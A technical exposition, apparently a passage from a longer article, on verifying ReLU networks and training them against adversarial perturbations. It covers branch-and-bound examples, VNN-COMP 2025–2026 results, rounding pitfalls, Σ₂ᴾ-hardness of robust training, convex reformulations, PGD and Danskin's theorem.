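Suppose we want to prove that the seven-cycle network's output stays below 6.5 everywhere in the unit box. The bound of 7 is too high, so we split the problem into two cases, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂. In each case one ReLU of the pair is on and the other is off, so the pair contributes exactly x₂ − x₁ or x₁ − x₂. We then solve the relaxation again in both branches. If a branch's bound is below 6.5, we close it. Otherwise we split it on another pair. If we find an input for which the real network outputs at least 6.5, we stop, because the claim is false. The procedure ends because the linear program is exact once the sign of every pair's difference is fixed.

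The first split does not help, because both branches still have a bound of 7. The second split, on x₂ and x₃, gives four branches. In two of them the values keep rising or keep falling from x₁ to x₃, so the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃) together contribute |x₃ − x₁|, which is at most 1. The other five pairs contribute at most 5, so each of these branches has a bound of 6 and we can close it. In the other two branches the direction changes at x₂, and the bound is still 7.

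Each further split round the ring closes two branches and leaves two open, until the last pair, x₇ and x₁. By then the first six pairs alternate in direction, so the first and sixth have opposite directions. The seventh pair shares a variable with each of them and must have the same direction as one of them, so all four remaining branches close.

| Pairs with a fixed sign | Nodes | Closed | Open |
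|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 4 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The tree has 1 + 2 + 6 × 4 = 27 nodes, so the method solves 27 linear programs instead of checking 128 corners. For a ring with an odd number n of inputs, it needs 4n − 1 nodes to show that the output stays below n − ½, while the number of corners doubles with each added input.

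This good result depends on the order of the splits. If we start with three pairs that have no inputs in common, such as (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and (x₅, x₆), no branch can close before the fourth split, and the tree grows to 47 nodes if we then split the remaining pairs in ring order. With this kind of start, the tree grows exponentially with the length of the ring. The result also depends on the constants M⁺ and M⁻. If both were 10, no branch could close until all seven pairs had a sign, and the tree would have 255 nodes.

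The amount of search also depends on the threshold. A threshold above 7 needs no splits, because the first relaxation proves the claim. For a threshold of 6 or less, an attack that finds the corner (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) disproves the claim. Only thresholds between the true maximum of 6 and the first bound of 7 require a search. Finding the maximum takes the same 27 nodes once the solver has this corner, because it can close every branch with a bound of at most 6.

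Soltanalian used the mixed-integer encoding to check the formula for the maximum of the gap networks. For networks built from 18 random formulas, with 72 to 188 ReLUs each, the solver's optimum matched the predicted maximum to within 10^(−14). Noisy versions with three inputs and 32 ReLUs allowed a different exact method. Such a network is linear between the 32 planes where its units switch, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a point where three planes meet, counting the box's six faces as planes. That leaves 8,436 triples to check.

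### How large the solvable networks have become

The 2017 solver Reluplex extended the simplex method for linear programs and split on a ReLU only when other repairs failed. Its main test set was 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), by Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, then applied the mixed-integer approach to networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. No solver could search through that many binary variables, so it can handle networks of this size only if the bounds in the first step fix nearly all of the units.

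Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems, using rented computers of similar cost. Each instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won both. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

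α,β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound method, but in most cases it replaces the linear programs with quicker bounds that a graphics processor can compute for many branches at once. For smaller networks it still uses the mixed-integer encoding. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines similar techniques. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it had no incorrect results in the main track.

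The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the 2026 sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
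| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Progress is clearest on the aircraft networks, where the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within two minutes.

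The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its instances the adversary can change only one pixel, so few units can switch. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their instances unsolved. On the traffic-sign classifiers, which store most of their weights as single bits, all 36 solved instances were solved by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of these classifiers robust.

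A random test image would usually be easier than the instances behind these percentages, because the organisers of the image sets removed instances that a quick bound could already prove. For the transformers, they also removed instances where an attack succeeded.

### Why trained networks are often easier

In the hard networks of the earlier proofs, the clean input is exactly where many units switch. The seven-cycle network has the clean input (½, …, ½), where all neighbouring inputs are equal, so all 14 ReLUs can switch for every positive ε. Suppose we keep the weights but move the clean input to (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and set ε = 0.1. For six of the seven pairs, the two inputs now differ by at least 0.6 throughout the box, so their 12 ReLUs have fixed signs. Only x₇ and x₁ can change order, so two linear programs are enough to find the maximum, which is again 6. Many units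 of a trained network likewise cannot switch near an ordinary image when ε is small.

Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, tests this explanation by rewriting a network so that more units can switch while the function stays the same. For example, if a unit's input z is never negative, the unit simply outputs z, and we could replace it by

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

This also equals z, but for a suitable c its two units switch inside the box. The competition included a set of 120 instances that mixed original networks with rewritten ones and allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 94. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, and a verifier can waste time on switches that don't affect the output.

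Trained networks are also easier to verify because the result is often not close. If the correct class leads by a wide margin throughout the box, even a loose bound proves it, and if the network fails badly, an attack quickly finds a bad input. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. This suggests that even on trained networks, most of the search goes into proofs, although the difference is exaggerated because some sets had easy proofs removed.

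Small constructed networks can be easy as well. One set in the competition translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks with one hidden layer, in the style of the Reluplex proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which NP-hardness allows for formulas of limited size. Two weaker tools, NNV and n2v from Vanderbilt University, found an input for every satisfiable formula but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, reflecting the asymmetry between NP and coNP.

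Some networks trained to be easy to verify are still hard. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with a method that aims for provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, or about 5%. The share was only 1.3% for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 8/255. For ε = 2/255 it was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. Verification can therefore be easier for a larger perturbation if the network was trained for it, probably because such training makes the network's behaviour simpler. Training for a larger perturbation also lowers accuracy. The standard network classified 57% of the clean images correctly at ε = 8/255, compared with 84% at ε = 2/255.

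### What exact adversarial training would cost

A hundred passes over the MNIST training images require solving the inner maximisation six million times, which takes about 69 days at one second per solve. If each of the nine wrong digits needs its own maximisation, the total rises to 625 days. The maximisations for different images in a batch are independent, so 100 machines could cut the 69 days to under 17 hours and the 625 days to about six. Exact training at one second per solve would therefore take a lot of computation but be possible.

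One second is optimistic for larger networks. In Kaulen's experiment, 2,994 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days. That averages about 50 seconds for each of the 60,000 runs, without counting the time taken by runs that finished. A hundred passes at this rate would take nine and a half years on one machine. Those runs also only checked whether a classifier was robust, while training needs the maximum loss, which can take longer to find. And the networks had already been trained in a way that makes verification easier, whereas exact training would have to start from a network that had not.

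Verifiers do help train small networks for control systems, where a property must hold for every state the system can be in. Cersyve, a toolkit for neural safety certificates, includes a training module guided by a verifier. Its competition networks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the three best tools on that set solved all 12 instances. Another set contains a network used to prove that a flying robot's controller is stable. That network has six inputs and 275 parameters, and its training method incorporates branch and bound. These systems have few inputs and need one guarantee for a whole region, so training them doesn't require the millions of separate searches that an image classifier would.

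### How exact answers go wrong

The most common failure is a time-out. A branch-and-bound solver that stops early still has a valid upper bound, but it may be no better than the one it started with. In the seven-cycle tree, some open branch has a bound of 7 until the last split, so a solver that stopped one split earlier would not have improved its upper bound.

Time-outs can also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the wider one had 60.3%. Images that timed out may or may not be robust, so the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust.

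Rounding causes subtler errors. Mathematical proofs about a network usually assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes with numbers of limited precision. Take a network with one input between 0.9 and 1 that gives the wrong class the score

16,777,216 − ReLU(x + 16,777,216),

and let the correct class have the constant score −½. In exact arithmetic the wrong class scores −x, which is at most −0.9, so a verifier can correctly prove that the classifier is robust. But 32-bit numbers just above 16,777,216 = 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds the sum inside the ReLU back to 16,777,216. The wrong class then scores 0 and wins on every input. The proof is valid for the mathematical function and false for the program that runs.

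Trained networks rarely contain such extreme constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter when the two classes' scores nearly tie somewhere in the box. One precaution is to prove that the correct class leads by more than the largest possible rounding error of the deployed network, rather than by more than 0.

Rounding errors can also make a verifier wrong. If an upper bound comes out slightly too low, the solver may close a branch that contains a bad input. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim this floating-point soundness for runs on a CPU, but not for runs on a GPU, which large networks need.

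Ladner and colleagues describe how rounding complicated the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could get credit for proving a claim and another for refuting it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed its threshold by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but did not count against another tool's proof. The closest cases remain uncertain even under this rule, because a different computer or order of additions may change the result.

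A false proof is also harder to detect than a false counterexample. The organisers can run the network on a proposed counterexample, but they penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid input that refutes it. This makes some scores hard to interpret. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones, and can report a property as proved when it finds no violation. Its author calls these results unsound, yet the tool received credit for 115 of them on the aircraft networks. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be an advance, but almost none of those instances have known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier would probably go unnoticed. ACT had ten incorrect results across the aircraft networks and one other set.

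Two test sets address this problem. The 3-SAT set has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result out of 60, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, gave eight. These tests can expose a faulty verifier, but a verifier that passes them may still produce an incorrect proof.

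A stronger safeguard is to have the solver write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For the seven-cycle network, this proof consists of the tree and a short calculation for each of its 14 closed branches. In the branch with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, for example, the first two pairs sum to x₃ − x₁, which is at most 1, and the other five add at most 5. A checker can confirm the proof with exact fractions, without relying on the solver's rounding or code. The proof for a harder network may be exponentially long. Even a correct proof covers only the mathematical function unless it also accounts for rounding in the deployed program. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

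## Choosing robust weights when the worst case can be computed

Suppose a device could instantly solve the inner maximisation, returning the worst input in the box for any network. We could use it to evaluate any weights we propose, but adversarial training would still have to choose which weights to try. If k weights can each be 0 or 1, trying every setting takes 2^k calls to the device.

### A choice followed by every possible reply

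Such questions belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ (read "sigma two P"). This class contains the yes/no questions of the form "is there a choice x such that, for every reply y, a polynomial-time check succeeds?", where the lengths of x and y are polynomial in the input size. NP questions have the same form without the reply y.

Suppose a trainer picks x, and an adversary who knows x then picks y to make one of these formulas true:

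A: (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y)

B: (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

Both formulas are satisfiable, so the NP question of satisfiability does not distinguish them. In formula A, the trainer can pick x = 0, which leaves "y and not y", and the adversary cannot make that true. Formula B is true whenever x and y differ, so the adversary can always make it true by picking a y that differs from x. The answer to the Σ₂ᴾ question "is there an x such that no y makes the formula true?" is therefore yes for A and no for B.

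Σ₂ᴾ is probably larger than NP because a good choice of x is not a certificate we can check quickly. Checking it means ruling out every reply, which is a coNP problem. Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP, and it equals NP only if NP equals coNP. Adding more rounds of choices and replies gives the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe each level is larger than the one below. Marro and Lombardi point out that, if so, even a device that solved NP-hard problems instantly would not let us solve Σ₂ᴾ-hard ones in polynomial time.

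This is true only for a device that we cannot look inside. An actual polynomial-time algorithm for the inner maximisation would prove that P equals NP. Whether there are weights that this algorithm finds to be robust is an NP question, so we could then answer it in polynomial time too. A fast algorithm for finding the worst input would therefore also give us a fast way to choose robust weights of limited precision.

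### Turning variables into weights

Marro and Lombardi prove in Theorem 3.7 that, given a ReLU classifier, a single input and a radius ε, it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether some allowed weights make the classifier robust around that input. The problem includes a function v that checks in polynomial time whether given weights are allowed. Robust here means that the predicted class is the same throughout the perturbation set, whether or not it is correct.

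They reduce from formulas like A and B, with clauses of three literals and many variables on each side:

1. The trainer's variables become weights, and v allows only the values 0 and 1. All other weights in the network are fixed.
2. The adversary's variables become inputs. The clean input is (½, …, ½), ε is ½, and an input above ½ counts as true.
3. The network outputs class 1 if the weights and inputs together satisfy the formula, and class 0 otherwise. At the clean input it always outputs class 0.

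The classifier is therefore robust exactly when the adversary cannot satisfy the formula. This also holds for fractional inputs, because the network first converts each one to true or false with a steep step. Inputs have limited precision, so the step can fit between two neighbouring values. The printed formula for the "or" gate outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0, but using the other step function in the same appendix corrects this.

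The 3-SAT network from the earlier proof shows the idea with fewer parts. For formula B, with the weight θ in place of x, it computes

N(y) = |y − ½| − ReLU(1 − θ − y) − ReLU(θ + y − 1).

Let N be the score of class 1 and let class 0 have the constant score ¼. If θ = 0, the adversary sets y = 1 and gets N = ½. If θ = 1, the adversary sets y = 0 and again gets N = ½, so neither allowed weight is robust. For formula A, the last unit becomes ReLU(y − θ). With θ = 0, N is then at most −½ for every y between 0 and 1, so this weight is robust.

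### The condition on the weights

The answer for formula B changes if θ can be a fraction. For θ between 0 and 1, the largest value of N over the box is |θ − ½|, so every θ strictly between ¼ and ¾ makes the classifier robust. At θ = ½ the output is 0 for every y. More generally, a trainer who can change every weight can set the output weights to zero, which makes the classifier constant and therefore robust around every input. If there is only one training example, the constant classifier can also label it correctly. The hardness in Theorem 3.7 therefore depends on limiting what the trainer may change.

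Requiring a minimum accuracy on a set of examples would be more natural, since it can rule out constant classifiers. The function v could express this requirement, but the proof uses only the restriction to 0 and 1, so it does not establish whether robust training with an accuracy requirement is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

The theorem's condition also contains a mistake. As printed, it requires weights such that *if* they are allowed, *then* the classifier is robust. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so any forbidden weights would count as a solution. For formula B, θ = 2 would be a solution. The answer would be yes for every instance that the reduction builds, so the problem would be trivial on these instances.

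The appendix mostly uses "and" instead. To show that the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, Marro and Lombardi check that the weights are allowed and that the classifier is robust. The main lemma of the hardness proof also joins these conditions with "and". Only the proof for other norms uses "if … then". The version in the conference proceedings has the same mismatch. The proof works if the statement uses "and".

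A different reduction also rescues the printed statement, provided that weights have limited precision. In this reduction, fixed weights that the trainer cannot change round each trainable value to 0 or 1 before the network uses it. This rounding replaces the restriction on v, so all values are allowed and "and" and "if … then" mean the same thing. The problem is still Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

### Whether this explains broken defences

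Attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, so under the usual conjecture it is easier in the worst case than choosing robust weights. Marro and Lombardi argue that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences, such as defensive distillation, a training method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke in 2016. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case, but they expect attacks to be easier in practice too, because formulas in which one choice must work against every reply are much harder for existing solvers than ordinary satisfiability.

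However, ordinary training is also hard in the worst case, and it works well in practice. Deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a threshold is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved this for networks with one hidden layer and specially designed connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. The version with some weights fixed in advance, as in Theorem 3.7, dates back to a 1992 proof by Zhang, according to the compendium *The Existential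 Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

Ordinary training is adversarial training with ε = 0, so adversarial training is at least as hard. The two-input result shows that choosing the weights can be hard even when the inner maximisation is easy, because finding the worst input of a network with two inputs and one hidden layer takes only polynomial time. But if worst-case hardness doesn't prevent ordinary training from succeeding, it cannot by itself explain why robust training fails.

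Requiring robustness does make quadratic classifiers harder to train. Ordinary training takes polynomial time if some quadratic classifier fits the data perfectly. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan prove that robust training is NP-hard unless the guaranteed radius may shrink by a large enough factor. This doesn't show that robust training is harder than attacking, because maximising a quadratic over a box, as the adversary must, is also NP-hard.

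Many defences may have failed for a simpler reason: their designers tested them with weak attacks. A network that survives a weak attack may never have been robust. When a stronger attack succeeds, we learn that the first evaluation was too optimistic, but not that better weights were hard to find. To support the complexity explanation, we would need cases where more robust weights exist and training doesn't find them.

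Several of the broken defences also have little to do with choosing weights. Marro and Lombardi list detectors that try to recognise adversarial examples, purifiers that clean the input, and defences that adapt at test time. These all act when the classifier runs, but the theorem is about training. They also mention advantages of the attacker that don't depend on complexity theory. An attacker can query the finished model and needs only one bad input, while a defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Together with weak testing, these advantages explain the broken defences at least as well as Theorem 3.7 does.

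### Counter-Attack: testing each input at run time

A defence that acts at run time can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi propose one called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack of radius ε on every input. If the attack finds an input that the classifier assigns to a different class, Counter-Attack flags the original input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

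The guarantee follows from the symmetry of distance. Suppose an adversary moves a clean input x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different class. Then x is also within ε of x′, so the attack on x′ succeeds and Counter-Attack flags x′. The theorem as printed is stated for attacks of radius at least ε, but the proof is for radius at most ε.

If a classifier with one input changes its answer at 0 and ε = 0.1, Counter-Attack flags everything between −0.1 and 0.1. An adversary must then change an input by more than 0.2 to move it from one unflagged region to the other. The same bound of 2ε holds for real-valued inputs in general, because two unflagged inputs of different classes cannot both be within ε of the point halfway between them. The adversary can still cause flags, for example by moving −0.15 to −0.05. If flagged inputs go to a person, this could create a lot of work.

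Running Counter-Attack is NP-hard because it requires deciding whether an adversarial example exists. To fool it with a perturbation larger than ε, the adversary needs a misclassified input whose entire ε-neighbourhood is assigned the same wrong class. The adversary again needs one choice that works against every reply, and Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a choice exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. In their reduction, each coordinate encodes two truth values. The adversary sets one by choosing the lower or upper half of the range, and the ε-neighbourhood then covers both possibilities for the other. They also show that attacking a defence is at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it. For example, if a classifier runs in polynomial time, attacking it is in NP.

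The reversal is weaker than it sounds because the reduction starts from a clean input that Counter-Attack would flag. The proof therefore covers an adversary who turns a flagged input into a wrong answer, but not one who starts from an input that the system would have answered. Counter-Attack also needs one exact verification per prediction, a practical burden that the complexity classes don't reflect. Replacing the exact attack with a faster heuristic one would still flag only vulnerable inputs, but it would miss some of them. A verifier that flags every input it cannot prove robust within a time limit would catch every vulnerable input but also flag some robust ones.

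### Making the choice of weights convex

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) removes the nested search for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It starts from Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen's method for ordinary training. Each hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. Once we fix this pattern, the unit's output on every example is linear in its weights. For every possible pattern, the method creates one unit with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight, and adds linear constraints that keep each unit to its pattern. Minimising a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights is then a convex problem.

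Its optimum equals that of ordinary training if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units always suffice. This doesn't contradict the ∃ℝ-completeness result, which is for networks with two outputs and a number of hidden units fixed in advance.

For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues require every unit to keep its state throughout the box around each training example. A unit with input weights u meets this condition at a clean input x if

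|u·x| ≥ ε(|u₁| + … + |u_d|).

The network is then linear on each box, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the exact worst case. This formula replaces the inner maximisation, and the remaining problem is convex for several common losses, including two-class cross-entropy.

The solution is a global optimum of this convex problem, and the method computes its worst-case loss on the training examples exactly. But the method excludes every network with a unit that switches inside a box, so the worst-case loss it finds is only an upper bound on the lowest achievable. It excludes, for example, the seven-cycle network, whose 14 units can all switch however small ε is. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new examples.

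The main difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ when the examples can be perturbed. Even without perturbations, the general bound for 40 points in the plane is about 11,000 patterns, and it grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. They prove that after sampling a number of patterns proportional to n, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss, but they do not directly bound the distance from the true optimum.

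The test used 600 small images of birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 36 sampled patterns and at most 72 hidden units. The method reached higher accuracy than standard adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it was minimising an upper bound. Standard training had therefore missed weights that were more robust. The complexity explanation depends on cases like this, though this one is very small.

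Standard methods also miss the optimum in ordinary training, where missing it can be an advantage. On 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, gradient-based training stopped at a squared loss of 422 after 74 seconds and classified 98.9% of the test images correctly. A general convex solver reduced the loss to 1.1 in about four hours, but its test accuracy was only 71%, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their faster convex method, stopped early at a loss of 223, matched the gradient-based accuracy in 13 minutes.

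Changing the activation function can remove the gap between the convex problem and the original one. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a convex problem for polynomial activations with the same optimum as the original adversarial training problem. Exact solutions are practical only for small instances. For deep image classifiers, the paper uses convex programs to retrain only the last two layers. This greatly improved robust accuracy in the experiments, but ordinary training still sets all earlier weights.

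## Training on the perturbations an attack finds

Exact solvers and convex reformulations only work for small networks, so most adversarial training relies on attacks. An attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and training treats the input where the attack stops as if it were the worst one. No fast attack has a guarantee that covers every network, so this method works only if the attack does well on the networks that come up in training.

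### From one gradient step to many

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper. It computes the gradient once, at the clean input x, and moves every coordinate by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The sign function turns each coordinate of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0. FGSM treats the network as if it were linear, so for two classes it finds the exact worst input if no ReLU switches on or off inside the box.

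Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each coordinate by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a coordinate has left the box, move it back to the nearest side. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
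5. Restart from other random points, and keep the input with the highest loss.

In the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) points out that the usual name, projected gradient descent, is wrong because the attack ascends the loss. Projecting onto a box is easy, even if pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that for a Euclidean ball with the same pixel limits, projecting onto the ball and the pixel range in turn gives an allowed input, but not always the nearest one.

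Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and seven steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Both attacks can get from the centre of the box to any corner, but not from one side to the opposite side. Their training loop puts the attack inside ordinary training:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD on each example with the current weights.
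3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked inputs, and average it over the batch.
4. Move the weights a small step against this average, and continue with the next batch.

The attack ran only once per image in each batch, since each image gets a new random start on the next pass. Every attack step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eight times as long as usual with seven attack steps and 41 times as long with 40. Solving each inner problem exactly would take far longer.

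The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% correctly on clean images and 3.5% under attack. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 89.3% correctly under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

### PGD on the seven-cycle network

In this example, the seven-cycle network again computes the wrong class's score f, and the correct class has a constant score of 5, so the attack's objective is to increase f. At the clean input (½, …, ½), both ReLUs in every pair have input 0. Whatever slope the software assigns to a ReLU at 0, the two units' contributions cancel, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD therefore never move from this point, even though f is at its minimum there.

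The attack can also get stuck at other points. At the corner (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), four neighbouring pairs differ, so f = 4. The gradient there is (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −2), which points out of the box in every coordinate, so the projection undoes each step. The corner is a local maximum, and no small change within the box increases f. The correct class still leads by 1 at this corner, so an attack that stops there labels the input safe, which is wrong because f reaches 6 at the worst input.

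For this network, we can work out where PGD ends from any random start. Call an input a peak if it is larger than both of its neighbours and a valley if it is smaller than both. Raising a peak or lowering a valley increases f, while moving an input that lies between its neighbours does not change f. PGD therefore pushes the peaks to 1 and the valleys to 0 and leaves the other inputs unchanged. It never creates a new peak, and a start with p peaks ends at f = 2p. For example, the attack moves (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1) to (1, 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0.7, 1, 0), where f = 4. We can find the share of starts that end at each value of f by counting the possible orderings of seven numbers on a ring.

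| Peaks at the start | Final value of f | Share of random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 37.8% |

A single run misses the maximum 62% of the time, but ten independent runs all miss it less than 1% of the time.

### What Danskin's theorem permits

The training loop computes the weight gradient as if the attacked input were fixed, although the worst input changes with the weights. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the box for weights θ. Suppose that the loss is differentiable in θ and that its gradient is continuous in both θ and the input. If the weights start moving in a direction d, then φ changes at the rate

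max over all worst inputs x* of d · ∇θ loss(θ, x*, y).

If there is only one worst input, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that input, and we can ignore how the worst input moves as the parameters change.

This shortcut can fail when there are several worst inputs. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that φ decreases along the negative gradient at any one worst input, if that gradient is not zero. Their proof shows that φ increases along the positive gradient. If φ were differentiable, it would then decrease in the opposite direction, but a maximum of several functions can increase in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary.

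Suppose, for instance, that two inputs tie for the worst loss and that their gradients with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Training on the first input moves the weights by −η(2, 1), where η is the learning rate. The loss at the first input falls by 5η, but the loss at the second rises by η, so the worst loss rises however small η is. Moving the weights by −η(0, 1) would have lowered both losses.

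Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that computes several adversarial examples for each training input and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example, a third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is (0, 1), the direction that lowers both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the method to text classifiers and gives the same reason for using several examples, which is that making a model less sensitive to one can make it more sensitive to others.

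Exact ties for the worst input are rare for arbitrary weights, but training tends to create near-ties because it lowers the loss at one bad input until another becomes the worst. Cevher's seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses.

Ties don't always cause harm. In a version of the seven-cycle network with adjustable weights θ₁, …, θ₇, each of the seven pairs contributes its weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The maximum is the sum of the weights minus the smallest one. All the weights equal 1 at first, and 14 corners tie for the maximum. A gradient step at one of these corners lowers six weights by η and reduces the maximum by 5η. The maximum falls because the gradients at the tied corners point in similar directions.

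The error in the corollary has mattered less in experiments than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values using the current batch). PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which the researchers say current theory cannot explain.

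### Training with an approximate worst input

Danskin's theorem also assumes an exact maximiser, which PGD often does not find. If the attack on the weighted seven-cycle network starts at the clean input, every difference xᵢ − xⱼ is zero, so the weight gradient is zero and training changes nothing. Training on the local maximum at the corner (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) is useful but slower, because the gradient step lowers only four weights and the true maximum falls by 3η instead of 5η.

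Mądry and colleagues justify training on a local maximum by noting that it is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to that region. This explains how training can fix the weaknesses that an attack finds. The argument doesn't bound the loss elsewhere in the box, and several perturbations can still tie for the maximum within the smaller region.

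An attack does not choose inputs at random, so it can reach points where a ReLU has no slope. If a network computes −ReLU(x − θ) − ReLU(θ − x), its maximum is at x = θ, where both ReLUs have input 0. Their argument that the missing slope at 0 should not matter relies on such points having measure zero, which only means that a random input would almost never hit one.

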